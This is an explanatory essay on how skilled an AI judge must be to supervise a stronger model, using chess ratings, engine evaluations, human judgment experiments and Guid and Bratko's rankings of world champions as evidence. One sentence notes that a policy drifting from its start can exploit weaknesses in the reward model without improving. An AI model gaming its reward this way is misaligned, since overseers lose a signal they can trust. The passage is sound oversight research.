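# How competent must an AI judge be to supervise strategic play?

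## Judges, players and the measurement of chess skill

AI feedback is a training signal that comes from an AI model instead of people. One model, the judge, compares or scores the outputs of a supervised model, and a training algorithm then changes the supervised model to produce more of the kind of output the judge rates higher. Developers use the method mainly because human comparisons are slow and costly to gather. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that labels from a language model cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

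The method goes back to Constitutional AI, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022. In that method, a model compares two samples using a written list of principles, and its preferences replace human labels of harmlessness (*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, 2026). Lee and colleagues later used an off-the-shelf model, with no fine-tuning for the task, to judge summaries and dialogue.

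Strategic play is harder to judge than summaries or short dialogues in one respect, because the judge cannot see the whole of what it is evaluating. A chess player may give up a piece for an attack that succeeds fifteen moves later, and until then a count of the pieces makes the decision look like a mistake. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (Liu, Che and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in Freeciv, an empire-building game of several hundred turns, where investments often bring benefits long after the player makes them. The piece count in chess and the scoreboard in Freeciv are both visible scores, meaning quantities that anyone can read from the present position. A judge that relies on a visible score will undervalue both the sacrifice and the investment. Chess is the game in which researchers can study most exactly how skilled a judge must be to avoid this error, and whether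 it can be less skilled than the model it supervises.

### From two outputs to a training signal

Training starts from a prompt, such as a text to summarise or a chess position to play from. The supervised model produces two outputs, and the judge picks one. When such choices become training data, the judge is a preference labeler.

Lee and colleagues give the labeler instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, and two candidates numbered 1 and 2. The label consists of the probabilities that the labeler assigns to the answers "1" and "2", so it can be 0.6 to 0.4. Language models tend to favour a candidate because of its position in the list, so the researchers ask twice, reversing the order the second time, and average the two answers.

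In the usual arrangement the labels then train a reward model, which gives any single output a numerical score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model. If outputs A and B have the scores r(A) and r(B), then

probability that the judge prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two outputs have equal scores, the labeler has a 50% chance of preferring either one, and a lead of 1 raises the chance for the higher-scoring output to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula fits the labeler's choices as closely as possible. Reinforcement learning then changes the supervised model, called the policy, so that its outputs earn higher scores. A penalty usually keeps the policy close to its starting point, because a policy that drifts too far can exploit weaknesses in the reward model without getting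 any better.

Developers can also leave out the reward model and have the judge score outputs directly during reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues had the judge rate each output from 1 to 10. Direct scoring avoids relying on a reward model that becomes outdated because it learned from the early policy's outputs, while the later policy produces outputs unlike any in that data. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a recent version in which the judge is a model that reasons before giving a verdict and can rate one output, a pair or a whole list.

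In both arrangements, the real quality of an output affects training only to the extent that the judge can detect it. A reward model does not remove this limit, because it learns to imitate the labeler's judgments, including the mistaken ones.

### When the supervised model is the better player

For their main runs, Lee and colleagues chose a labeler much larger than the model in training. That isn't always possible, because the strongest available model has no stronger model to label for it. A model that starts out weaker than its labeler may also overtake it as it trains. We therefore need to know what happens when the supervised model plays better than its labeler.

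One argument for optimism is that judging is easier than playing. A club player can often follow a grandmaster's combination once it is on the board, even if they would never have found it themselves. The judge also has to compare only two candidate moves, while the player had to search among thirty or forty legal ones.

A simple argument against this concerns cases where the judge and the supervised model differ. If a judge rates moves with the same evaluation and the same amount of thought that it would use to choose its own, it will rate its own choice at least as high as every alternative. When the supervised model finds a better move, the judge will rate that move no higher than its own choice, and usually lower, so the label discourages exactly the moves in which the supervised model is ahead. To avoid this, the judge needs something extra when judging, such as more time, a view of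 how the game went on, or help from another program. How much this problem matters in practice depends on what kind of mistakes the judge makes and on what it has to judge.

### Moves, positions, games and players

A judge evaluates a move by comparing it with other moves from the same position, so it does not need to know who is winning. If it overrates White's attack by the same amount after each move, the error does not affect the comparison. But the judge must see the reply that refutes a bad move, because missing a single reply in a sharp position can reverse its verdict.

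A verdict on a position is a forecast. Two positions from different games may have little in common, so fewer shared factors cancel out when a judge compares them. Strong human players rely partly on chunks, familiar groups of pieces that they store and recognise as one unit. The forecast also depends on who will play the rest of the game. King and queen against king and rook is generally a win, but a difficult one. In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan recounts how the programmer Ken Thompson challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne in 1978 to win this ending against a computer with perfect tables of it. Browne failed at his first try, so a judge that forecast a win would have been wrong about that attempt, even though the starting position was a win with correct play. After long study, he succeeded at his second try, capturing the rook on the fiftieth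 and last move that the rules allowed him.

Anyone who knows the rules can tell who won a chess game. Judging who played well takes far more skill, because players also win through their opponents' blunders, and the judge has to divide the credit among perhaps forty moves on each side. The result is indisputable, but as a training signal it arrives only once, after some eighty decisions. Opinions about individual positions can provide a signal more often, but they are open to dispute.

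A judge can calculate a player's general strength from the results of enough games without knowing anything about chess. Without results, as with players of different eras who never met, the judge has to evaluate their moves, but it can average over thousands of them. Some of its mistakes then cancel out, so it might rank two players correctly while misjudging many of their individual moves. Success at ranking players is therefore weak evidence that a judge could label single moves for training.

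### Elo ratings

Chess suits this subject first of all because players have measured their skill on a common scale for decades. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength from which one can calculate the expected score between two players, with a win counting as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Glickman and Doan (2025), in *The US Chess Rating system*, give the formula that the American federation uses. For the weaker player, where the gap is the difference between the two ratings, it reads

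expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

A player rated 400 points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. This is the player's expected share of the points, not the chance of winning. Over a hundred games, a player could score 9% with 9 wins and 91 losses, or with 18 draws and 82 losses. The expected score is 24% at a gap of 200 points and 1% at 800. The world federation, FIDE (2023), uses a printed table with a slightly different curve, which gives the weaker player 8% at 400 points.

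A player's new rating is the old one plus a factor K times the difference between actual and expected score. FIDE sets K at 10 for players who have reached 2400. If a player rated 2500 draws with one rated 2100, the stronger player scores 0.5 instead of the expected 0.92 and loses about four rating points.

According to Regan, players use the term "master" for ratings of 2200 and above, and the grandmaster title requires 2500. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Magnus Carlsen first in December 2026, with a rating of 2804. A master rated 2200 would have an expected score of 3% against him.

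The Elo curve is the Bradley–Terry curve in different units, with a reward difference of 1 corresponding to about 174 rating points. A reward model in effect rates answers as a chess federation rates players. In both cases only the differences between ratings matter, because adding the same amount to every rating would leave the predictions unchanged. Checkmate decides a chess game regardless of what anyone thinks of the play, but in AI feedback the ratings are based on the judge's opinion.

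Elo ratings are an imperfect measure of judges because they measure playing, and a good player need not be an equally good judge of other people's moves. The rating gap between a supervised model and its judge is a convenient stand-in for the difference in ability that matters for supervision.

### Engines and centipawns

An engine is a program that plays chess and evaluates positions. It measures one side's advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. In the traditional scheme that Regan describes, a knight or bishop is worth 300 to 350 centipawns, a rook about 500 and a queen 850 to 1,000. The engine adds up these values, then adjusts the total for factors such as king safety, piece mobility and pawns with a clear path forward.

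The engine combines this evaluation with search. It tries each of its own moves, then each reply, then each of its answers, searching one ply (a move by one side) deeper at a time and assuming that both sides choose their best moves. Suppose White can take a pawn or make a quiet move. At one ply, the capture scores +100 and the quiet move 0. At two plies, the engine finds that Black can answer the capture by winning a knight, so the capture's score drops to about −200 and the quiet move becomes the better choice. Much of the difference between a weak judge and a strong one is that the strong one looks further ahead before evaluating the position.

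The meaning of the centipawn has changed over the years. The developers of Stockfish, a free engine that regularly wins the engine championships, redefined the unit after finding that the engine's evaluations were no longer closely tied to material. An evaluation of +1.00 now means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong engine, and 0.00 means an almost certain draw. "Half a pawn" in an older study may therefore not be the same quantity as in a newer one.

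Chess engines are far stronger than any person, but nobody can say by how much. Stockfish has been rated above 4000 on some engine rating lists, but each list has its own pool of opponents, so its ratings are not comparable with human ratings. If 4000 did apply on the human scale, Carlsen could expect about one draw in 500 games against Stockfish. Measuring its rating on that scale would require humans to draw and win a fair number of games, so the developers call it almost impossible. Differences between engines are still measurable, and the newest release, Stockfish 19, is up to 44 Elo points stronger than its predecessor.

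Chess is attractive for studying judges mainly because engines play far better than people. Researchers can check a judge's verdict on a world champion's move against a player much stronger than both. The usual reference standard, against which they check verdicts, is a deep engine search, but it can be wrong. Stockfish reaches great depth by discarding most of the tree. At depth 50, version 15.1 considered on average about 1.5 moves per ply, out of the twenty to forty available, so it can overlook a short forced mate. Comparing engines does not fully solve this problem, because some share training data. Stockfish's developers trained version 19's network on hundreds of billions of positions that they had rescored with a network from Leela, a rival engine, so agreement between the two is not quite independent confirmation.

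### Solved endgames

Some positions need no estimate. Every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss under perfect play, and programmers have computed the result for endings with few pieces. They start from all the checkmates and work backwards, marking the positions from which a player can force one. When they can find no more wins, the remaining positions are draws. The longest win that Regan reports from the seven-piece tables takes 545 moves.

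Complete tables exist for all endings with up to seven pieces, kings included. *Op1*, from the free chess site Lichess, describes a partial set for eight pieces, which the site has put online. The set holds only about 1.3% of the legal eight-piece positions, but roughly half of those that occur in practical games. One such position comes from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, where a single bishop move would have held the draw. Analysts needed about thirty years to establish this convincingly, and the table now gives the answer at once. Lichess does not expect full eight-piece tables in the near future. A game begins with 32 pieces, so for most of its length positions have to be judged by the engine's estimate or by the result of playing on many times.

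### Random and systematic error

Two judges can be wrong equally often and still differ greatly in their value as labelers. The international committee that maintains the vocabulary of measurement, JCGM, defines random error as the part that varies unpredictably when one repeats a measurement, with an average that one generally assumes to be zero. Systematic error is the part that stays. Take a position whose true value is 0 centipawns, which two judges evaluate four times each:

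- Random error: +40, −30, +10, −20. The average is 0.
- Systematic error: +60, +50, +40, +50. The average is +50.

Taking more readings reduces random error but not systematic error. A systematic error tends to occur whenever a position has a particular feature, and to go in the same direction each time. In the ending of queen against rook, for example, players before the computer tables took it as an axiom that the defending rook had to stay close to its king, according to Regan. The tables showed that the rook could often hold out longer by leaving its king and harassing the attacker from the side. A vote among a hundred masters on such a defence would have given the wrong answer because they shared the same mistaken belief.

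Majority voting improves a judge's accuracy only when the judge is right more than half the time. If a judge is right 60% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of three votes is right 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If a misleading feature lowers the judge's accuracy to 30% on some class of positions, a majority of three is right 22% of the time, and a majority of 101 is almost always wrong.

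Language models that act as judges make systematic errors. *CyclicJudge* (2026) lists preferences for answers in a certain place in the order, for longer answers and for the model's own writing. Developers can cancel the effect of order by judging each pair again with the candidates swapped, so that the bias favors each candidate once. Swapping does not correct a judge that overrates material, because a position with an extra rook has it in either order. Adding more judges may not help either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that language models share training data and model families, so their errors may not be independent, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) argues that this independence matters more than the number of judges.

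## Chess players asked to evaluate positions

Researchers can measure how far playing strength carries over into judging by showing players of known rating the same positions and comparing their verdicts with an engine's. Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) did this in *Intuition in chess* with 63 tournament players rated from about 2000 to above 2800. Eight were rated over 2700, at a time when only 39 people in the world were.

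### Five seconds per position

The players saw each of 56 positions for five seconds. Then the screen went blank and they chose one of seven verdicts, from a decisive advantage for Black, through equality, to a decisive advantage for White. The researchers numbered these from −3 to +3 and measured a player's error as the distance between the player's verdict and that of the chess engine Fritz 12. Fritz is fallible, but it was much stronger than a person with five seconds to think. If Fritz rated a position +1 (a small advantage for White) and the player rated it −1 (a small advantage for Black), the error was 2.

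The positions came from recent games between professionals rated around 2600. The researchers avoided games between the world's top players because annotators publish verdicts on those games, and a participant might have remembered a verdict. Each of the seven verdicts was the right answer for eight positions.

| Group | Players | Mean rating | Mean error (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate masters | 14 | 2106 | 1.58 |
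| Masters | 15 | 2314 | 1.52 |
| International players | 17 | 2486 | 1.39 |
| World-class players | 17 | 2691 | 1.17 |

Stronger players judged better, but players at every level made large errors. Someone who always answered "equal" would have had a mean error of 1.71 steps (12/7). The candidate masters improved on that by 0.13 steps and the world-class players by 0.54. This is a harsh comparison, because a player who uses the whole scale risks larger errors than one who always answers "equal". Picking verdicts at random would give a mean error of 2.29. Mean error also doesn't measure how often a player would put two positions in the right order, which is all that a preference labeler has to do.

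Chassy and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the results:

error = 3.148 − 0.000721 × Elo rating

The line gives 1.63 steps for a player rated 2100 and 1.20 for one rated 2700. The weaker player could expect about 3% of the points in a game between them, yet as five-second judges they differ by less than half a step. This may be partly because a game involves about forty decisions per side, so a small edge in each adds up. It may also be partly because five seconds leave little time for calculation, where the stronger player's lead could be larger.

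Rating accounted for 44% of the variance between players in average error. When the researchers divided the answers by response time, so that each player's average rested on fewer positions, rating explained only 15% to 19% of the variance for answers given within four seconds, and almost none for those that took between four and five. So a rating predicts a judge's performance over fifty positions fairly well, but predicts any single verdict much less well.

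The mean error was also higher on positions with more pieces, rising from 1.31 with about 16 pieces to 1.50 with about 25. By the fitted line, that difference corresponds to about 260 rating points.

Players also did worse the further a position was from equality. Chassy and colleagues suggest that strong players have little reason to study lost positions closely, but concede that they had few positions for each verdict. The scale may also contribute, because a player can be wrong by at most three steps on an equal position but by as many as six on a decisively won one. A cautious judge who shifts every verdict towards equality will also look worst at the extremes, though such a judge might still rank every won position above every lost one.

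### Chunks and templates

Chess manuals advise players to compare the two sides' material, king safety, mobility, pawn structure and several other factors. Chassy and colleagues doubt that anyone can work through such a list in five seconds, since just counting two dozen pieces one by one would take longer. The usual explanation of how players evaluate positions instead comes from research on memory.

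In 1946 the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot published a study of players thinking aloud about a position. Players of every level considered only a few of the legal moves, and the best players turned to the good ones early. He also showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory, which masters did far better than weaker players. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated the memory test with real positions and with randomly placed pieces. The masters' advantage disappeared on the random boards, so they could not simply have had better memories.

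Chase and Simon's explanation was chunking. Short-term memory holds roughly seven items for beginners and masters alike. For a beginner, each item is a single piece. A master who recognises a castled king with three pawns and a knight in front of it can store those five pieces as one item, and with chunks of three or four pieces can hold a whole middlegame position. A random board has almost no familiar groups, so the master also has to remember single pieces. When rebuilding a position, players put down several pieces in quick succession, paused, and then put down the next few. Chase and Simon used these pauses to find the boundaries between chunks.

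Chunks matter for judging because a player who recognises one of these patterns also recalls the plans that usually go with it, the tactics to watch for, and often an evaluation. Gobet and Simon compared a computer simulation with experimental results and found support for the usual estimate that a master stores some 50,000 chunks. Players remembered mirror-image positions less well, so a chunk probably records particular pieces on particular squares. A judge who knows an attack well on one side of the board may therefore be slower to recognise it on the other.

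Players who did a distracting task between seeing a position and rebuilding it still remembered much of it, which the original theory could not explain by short-term memory alone. Gobet and Simon proposed template theory in response. When a player sees the same chunk very often, it develops into a template, with a core that stays the same and slots for the parts that vary. The core might be the pawn formation that results from a common opening, and one slot might record where the queen's bishop has gone. Filling a slot takes about a quarter of a second, so a master can build a fairly complete description of a familiar type of position within five seconds.

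The effect of piece count in the five-second experiment fits this account. More pieces mean more chunks to identify, and players judge the position less accurately when time runs out before they have identified them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart had proposed that experts grasp a situation as a whole rather than assembling it from parts, in which case nine extra pieces should have made little difference.

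Eye-tracking results are consistent with the memory tests. In *Visual Span in Expert Chess Players*, Reingold, Charness and colleagues (2001) found that experts take in a much larger part of the board at a glance than weaker players do, but only when the pieces are arranged meaningfully.

Psychologists still disagree about how much of chess skill chunks can explain. *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* (Gong, Ericsson and Moxley, 2015) compared 25 rated players with 25 people who could not correctly say how a knight or a pawn moves. The study counted pieces as a chunk only if a person recalled them together on two separate attempts, so it did not rely on pauses to identify chunks. The players' chunks differed from the non-players' in nearly every respect, and the largest chunks of higher-rated players were bigger than those of lower-rated players.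 Other researchers have argued that strong players also group positions by abstract relations, such as what attacks what, which would make their knowledge less tied to particular squares.

Patterns seem to matter from early in a player's training. Petrova (2026), in *The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players*, reports on an experiment by Isidoro Astudillo-Sandoval and colleagues with 51 university students who had between six months and two years of basic training. The students saw forty positions, half real and half random, for five seconds each and rebuilt them. Their accuracy on the real positions was the best predictor of their playing strength and explained 35% of the differences in it, while tests of planning and mental flexibility did not predict it. This is weaker evidence against search than it may seem, because the planning test was a puzzle with discs and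 pegs, which is very different from calculating chess moves, and the researchers had to estimate the students' ratings from ten chess puzzles. Good recall may also be a by-product of skill, if students remember positions better because they understand them.

### Positions without familiar patterns

The theories make different predictions about how well a master can judge a position made of unfamiliar patterns. Chunking theory predicts that the master will do about as badly as a club player, because the master's advantage comes mostly from recognizing familiar patterns. Template theory predicts that the master will keep a small advantage. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* attributes experts' slight advantage in remembering random boards to the few familiar groups that appear in them by chance. If skill is mainly calculating ahead, the master should keep most of the advantage,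 provided there is time to calculate.

The psychologist Dennis Holding defended the last of these views, that strong players are strong because they look further ahead and better evaluate the positions they reach. In 1979 he gave players three minutes for each position and found that the better players evaluated more accurately. Neil Charness reported a similar result for endgames in 1981, giving players ten seconds for each position. Players can calculate a lot in three minutes, so Holding's result does not show whether the better players recognised more or searched more. As Chassy and colleagues point out, the strongest participants in both studies were also below expert level, which begins at a rating of 2000.

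In a more telling experiment in 1982, Holding and Robert Reynolds used positions with the pieces placed more or less at random. Stronger players remembered these positions no better than weaker players did, as Chase and Simon would have expected, but the stronger players still chose better moves. Something other than a store of familiar positions was helping them, probably search.

Defenders of pattern recognition can reply that when a player calculates from a random position, familiar patterns such as an exposed king, a fork or a pinned knight may appear after a move or two. *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* (Gobet, 1997) describes how templates could help players look ahead by letting them store imagined positions faster, think in terms of types of position as well as single moves, and restore details that fade from the mental image. On this view, search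 and recognition are hard to separate even in principle, because each step of the search relies on recognition.

The five-second experiment does not show how well players evaluate positions that don't come from real games, because all its positions did. Holding and Reynolds's study does not show this either, because it asked players for moves rather than evaluations, and a player can often find a good move in a chaotic position without any idea who is winning.

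### Grandmasters short of time

Another way to separate the two is to limit thinking time. If experts rely mostly on recognition, they should play almost as well fast as slowly. Some early results suggested they do. Roberta Calderwood and colleagues found in 1988 that masters kept up the quality of their moves in blitz games, with a few seconds per move, while weaker players did not. But each group had only three players, and the expert who graded the moves could not tell the groups apart even in the slow games, where the masters should have won almost every time.

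*Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) used a much better natural experiment. In 1998 and 1999 the tournament at Wijk aan Zee in the Netherlands held a blitz event alongside the main one. Twenty grandmasters with an average rating of 2671 played in both, producing 104 pairs of games between the same opponents. The average time per move was three minutes in the main event and 7.5 seconds in the blitz. The chess engine Fritz 9 compared each move with the best one it could find.

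In the slow games, 20% of moves were worse than the engine's choice, by an average of about one pawn. In the blitz games, 27% were worse, by an average of about one and a half pawns. The average loss over all moves rose from 0.20 pawns in the slow games to 0.38 in blitz, and 18 of the 20 players did worse in blitz.

Vidulich and Tsang then examined eleven world championship matches with recorded times for each move. The seven champions had two and a half hours for their first forty moves. Their errors grew as move 40 approached and fell sharply just after it, when they received more time. Moves made in under a minute were accurate as long as the player had more than five minutes left, and much less so once time was short. The champions could evidently tell which positions needed no thought, but they played worse when a lack of time forced them to move quickly in positions that did need it.

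Vidulich and Tsang count Chassy and colleagues among those who make intuition the primary basis of expertise, and regard their own results as evidence against that position. The two groups disagree less than this suggests, because Chassy and colleagues state that players search a great deal when they have time, and they measured evaluations of positions, while Vidulich and Tsang measured moves. The argument from blitz also has a gap. If everyone plays worse without time to calculate, calculation contributes to everyone's play, but the difference between strong and weak players could still come mostly from recognition. In another study that Vidulich and Tsang discuss, rankings in blitz accounted for 64% to 81% of the variance in rankings based on slow games, so whatever makes some players better than others in slow games largely does so in blitz too.

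It could survive because strong players also calculate better when they are in a hurry. Yu-Hsuan Chang and David Lane found that even when players had five minutes for all their moves, stronger players sometimes spent more than a minute and a half on a single move. Blitz reduces search but does not eliminate it, and the five-second test probably does not eliminate it either. Players in that test could keep thinking after the position disappeared, although most answered within two and a half seconds and the stronger players took no longer than the weaker ones.

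The same difficulty affects an often-cited case about Garry Kasparov. When he played several masters or grandmasters at once, with much less time for each game, his results corresponded to a rating of 2646 instead of his usual 2750. Gobet and Simon considered this loss small and took it as evidence for recognition. Critics replied that a 104-point drop would have moved the best player in the world to about sixtieth place.

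### When a familiar idea blocks a better one

A large store of patterns can also mislead. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water with jugs. People who had practised one method on several puzzles kept using it when a shorter one was available, and 64% failed a later puzzle that required the shorter method, compared with 5% of people without the practice.

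Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, tested whether a familiar solution stops chess players from finding a better one. They showed players a position with two winning lines and asked for the shortest win. One line was a smothered mate in five moves, a pattern every trained player knows, in which White sacrifices the queen to block the enemy king's last escape square and then mates with a knight. The other was a less familiar mate in three. All six grandmasters found the shorter mate, as did half of the international masters and 18% of the masters, but none of the eleven candidate masters did. The researchers then moved one black bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked, and showed the new position to the players who had failed. All of them found the mate in three.

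So they knew the idea, but the familiar solution had kept them from seeing it. To measure the size of this effect, the researchers gave weaker players only the version without the smothered mate. Of those rated between 1800 and 2000, 63% solved it, which is close to the international masters' result when the smothered mate was present. Across skill levels, the familiar solution lowered experts' performance to that of players rated about 600 points below them. The loss was similar in four other tactical problems.

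In another experiment, reported in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tracked players' eye movements. Candidate masters who had spotted the smothered mate said they were looking for a shorter solution, but their eyes stayed on the squares involved in the smothered mate. Their first idea directed their attention to evidence that supported it, without their noticing.

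The experiment overstates the problem for a judge in one respect, because a candidate master who was shown both mates could count the moves. But a judge often has to find something that nobody has pointed out, such as the reply that refutes an attractive move, and a familiar idea could get in the way of that just as it does for a player.

The third experiment by Bilalić and colleagues resembles judging more closely. Twelve players who specialised in a particular opening saw three similar positions. In the first, Black's best plan was to push a pawn. In the second, a white bishop stood on a different square, which made the push bad. All twelve players solved both. In the third, the bishop was still on that square, but a knight had also moved, and the push was good again. Four of the five grandmasters found it, but the fifth and all seven masters and candidate masters did not.

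Most of the players mentioned the right plan but judged it bad, so showing it to them would not have helped. They gave one feature the same weight it had deserved in the previous position, though it deserved less in this one. The grandmasters also distrusted the plan at first, but they were dissatisfied with the alternatives too, so they came back to it and worked out what the knight had changed.

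These errors are systematic, and the eleven candidate masters who missed the mate in three would have been unanimously wrong in a vote. Players also don't seem to know how prone they are to such errors. Twelve experts who had seen both mates guessed that 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one.

The effect has limits. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, gave players positions in which the familiar move was a blunder. All of the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and they gradually looked less at the squares connected with it. A familiar move seems to do the most harm when it is good enough to satisfy the player. A judge with this weakness would seldom approve a blunder but might well prefer a decent conventional move to an excellent unusual one.

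### Players refuting their own plans

Cowley and Byrne (2004), in *Chess Masters' Hypothesis Testing*, studied how players search for flaws in a move. They gave players three minutes to choose a move in each of several positions with equal chances and recorded the lines they considered aloud. Afterwards, each player said whether each line ended well, badly or neutrally for them, and a chess engine, Fritz 8, evaluated the final position of each line. They compared in detail five masters, one of them a grandmaster, and five experienced club players rated around 1500.

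Over three positions, the masters found an average of 3.2 lines that they correctly judged to be bad for themselves, while the club players found 1.2. The masters therefore discovered more often why a plan of theirs would fail. With five players in each group, the difference is statistically significant by the usual standard only if one assumes its direction in advance, so it is weak evidence on its own.

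The masters' verdicts agreed with the engine's for 6.6 lines per player, or 56% of the lines the researchers could check. The club players' verdicts agreed for 2.4 lines per player, or 28%. Choosing among the three verdicts at random would have given about 33%. The club players considered nearly as many lines as the masters did, but they could not tell whether the resulting positions were good or bad.

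The players were also too optimistic more often than they were too pessimistic. Club players were too optimistic about an average of 5 lines each and too pessimistic about 1.2. For masters, the averages were 3.4 and 1.8, though the difference in optimism between the groups could be due to chance. The optimism probably comes partly from players' attachment to their own ideas, which a judge of someone else's moves need not share. It may also come from failing to notice the opponent's best reply, which would affect a judge just as much.

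### Missing patterns and missing search

A less skilled judge knows fewer patterns and searches less well, and these weaknesses matter in different tasks. Knowing fewer patterns is the main handicap when the judge must quickly evaluate a position from an ordinary game, though the handicap is moderate among players rated above 2000. When the judge must choose between two moves in a sharp position, poor search can be enough to cause the wrong choice. Knowing many patterns does not help if the right verdict depends on an exception to them.

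Extra time is the easiest thing to give a judge. In a 2012 experiment described by Vidulich and Tsang, Jerad Moxley and colleagues tested how it affects chess players' decisions. Two groups, with mean ratings of 2194 and 1836, had five minutes to find the best move in each position while thinking aloud. In both groups, the moves players finally chose were better than the first ones they mentioned, especially in difficult positions, where players kept their first idea only about a quarter of the time. The stronger group, rated some 350 points higher, still chose better moves than the weaker group.

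The results for club players in Cowley and Byrne's experiment suggest why time has this limit. A player who looks ahead from a position that is hard to judge must then judge several later positions. Even a weak judge can evaluate a line that ends in mate or the loss of a queen, so in those cases searching deeper makes up for a lack of knowledge. But if the line ends in a slightly better pawn structure or a lasting attack for a sacrificed piece, the judge needs the same knowledge of patterns they lacked at the start, and misjudging the final position leads them to misjudge the first move.

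## A weaker chess program ranks the world champions

A weak judge's verdicts may be informative in large numbers even if each one is unreliable. In 2006 Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko, computer scientists at the University of Ljubljana, used tens of thousands of verdicts from the chess engine Crafty to compare fourteen world champions, from Wilhelm Steinitz, who won the first title match in 1886, to Vladimir Kramnik. Crafty was rated about 2620, while champions since Bobby Fischer have been rated around 2800. If engine and human ratings are comparable, Crafty would be expected to score about 26% against such a player.

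### Average loss per move

Guid and Bratko, in *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions*, had Crafty evaluate two moves in each position: the one the champion played and the one Crafty preferred. The difference is the champion's loss on that move. If Crafty's choice is worth +50 centipawns and the champion's move +30, the loss is 20. If the two moves are the same, the loss is 0. A champion's score is the average:

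average loss = sum of |value of Crafty's choice − value of the move played| / number of moves

The study covered 1,397 games from title matches, with over 37,000 positions. It started at move 12 of each game because recent champions benefit from a century of progress in opening theory. Guid and Bratko also left out positions where Crafty valued both moves at more than two pawns in either side's favor, because a player who is winning easily often prefers a safe move to the best one, and a player who is losing may gamble. Crafty searched to a fixed depth of 12 plies, or 13 in endgames, so it spent more time on complicated positions.

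José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, came first with an average loss of 10.1 centipawns, just ahead of Kramnik with 10.6. The next ten, from Anatoly Karpov (12.8) to Mikhail Botvinnik (15.8), were within about three centipawns of one another. Max Euwe (17.8) and Steinitz (23.0) came last. The difference between the two opponents' average losses in a game correlated at 0.89 with its outcome.

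When a champion sees further than Crafty, the engine makes the mistake but, as Regan, Haworth and Di Fatta point out in *Chess Performance Benchmarking*, the method counts it against the player. One reader took Garry Kasparov's score of 12.9 to mean that Crafty would gain a pawn on him every eight moves on average, which would follow only if the whole score came from Kasparov's own mistakes.

### Changing the strength of the judge

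Many readers objected that an engine rated 2620 could not assess players better than itself. Some also expected it to favour players of about its own strength. If the ranking depends on the judge's strength, a weaker or stronger engine should produce a different ranking.

Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) weakened Crafty by limiting how far it looked ahead, and compared its rankings at every depth from 2 to 12 plies. Ken Thompson had found in 1982 that one extra ply added more than 200 rating points. The gain shrinks at greater depths, but the two-ply version was still far weaker than the twelve-ply one. The champions' average losses were higher at shallow depths, where Crafty's own choices were worse. Even at two or three plies, though, Crafty put the players who stood clearly apart from the rest in the right order.

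The researchers also drew 100 random sets of 500 positions for each champion and ranked the players again at each depth. Capablanca had the best score in 95% of the combinations of set and depth (Guid, 2010, *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving*).

The middle of the ranking was much less certain. A significance test separated only 48 of the 91 pairs of champions, and 23 of those 48 included Capablanca or Kramnik. Fischer was especially hard to place, because only about 600 of his positions qualified, compared with more than 5,000 each for Botvinnik and Karpov. He was eighth in the 2006 study but eleventh in Guid's later version, which omitted the extra ply in endgames.

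Guid and Bratko's 2011 paper, *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, tested three judges stronger than Crafty: Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3. It compared Capablanca, Euwe and Steinitz with a control group of more than 20,000 positions from the other champions. At every search depth, all three engines ranked Capablanca first, then the control group, then Euwe, then Steinitz.

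Guid and Bratko then had Rybka 3 analyse the play of all fourteen champions, at depths of up to 10 plies. At almost every depth, Capablanca again ranked ahead of Kramnik, and Petrosian, Botvinnik, Euwe and Steinitz followed in the same order as before. But Rybka 3 ranked Kasparov above Karpov at every depth, whereas Crafty had always ranked Karpov higher. This is not surprising, since Crafty's scores for the two had differed by less than 0.2 centipawns.

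Fischer's score was also significantly better under Rybka 3, and this difference is harder to dismiss. With so few positions, it could come from a handful of moves that one engine misjudged, or it could come from a difference in style between the engines. Guid and Bratko concluded that an engine's style may affect the ranking to a limited extent.

The ranking also depends on the choice of games. Charles Sullivan analysed 617,446 positions from the champions' whole careers, ranked the champions by their best ten years, and got a somewhat different order.

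### Why a weak judge can rank stronger players

Guid and Bratko answered their readers with a simple model, which Guid later set out in more detail. Three players find the best move in 90%, 80% and 70% of positions, and the judge finds it in 70%. Each position also has ten inferior moves, and anyone who misses the best move picks one of these at random. The judge approves of a player's move if both found the best move or if both chose the same wrong one. If p is the player's chance of finding the best move and q the judge's,

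share of moves approved = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) / 10

The three players get 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. All three figures are far too low, but the order is right, and the judge does not favour the third player, who is exactly as good as the judge.

In this model, a judge will rank the players correctly, given enough positions, if it finds the best move more often than one time in eleven, the rate for random guessing. But a weaker judge needs more positions. If the judge finds the best move only 20% of the time, the first two players match its choice 18.8% and 17.6% of the time, and telling them apart with the same confidence takes about twenty times as many positions.

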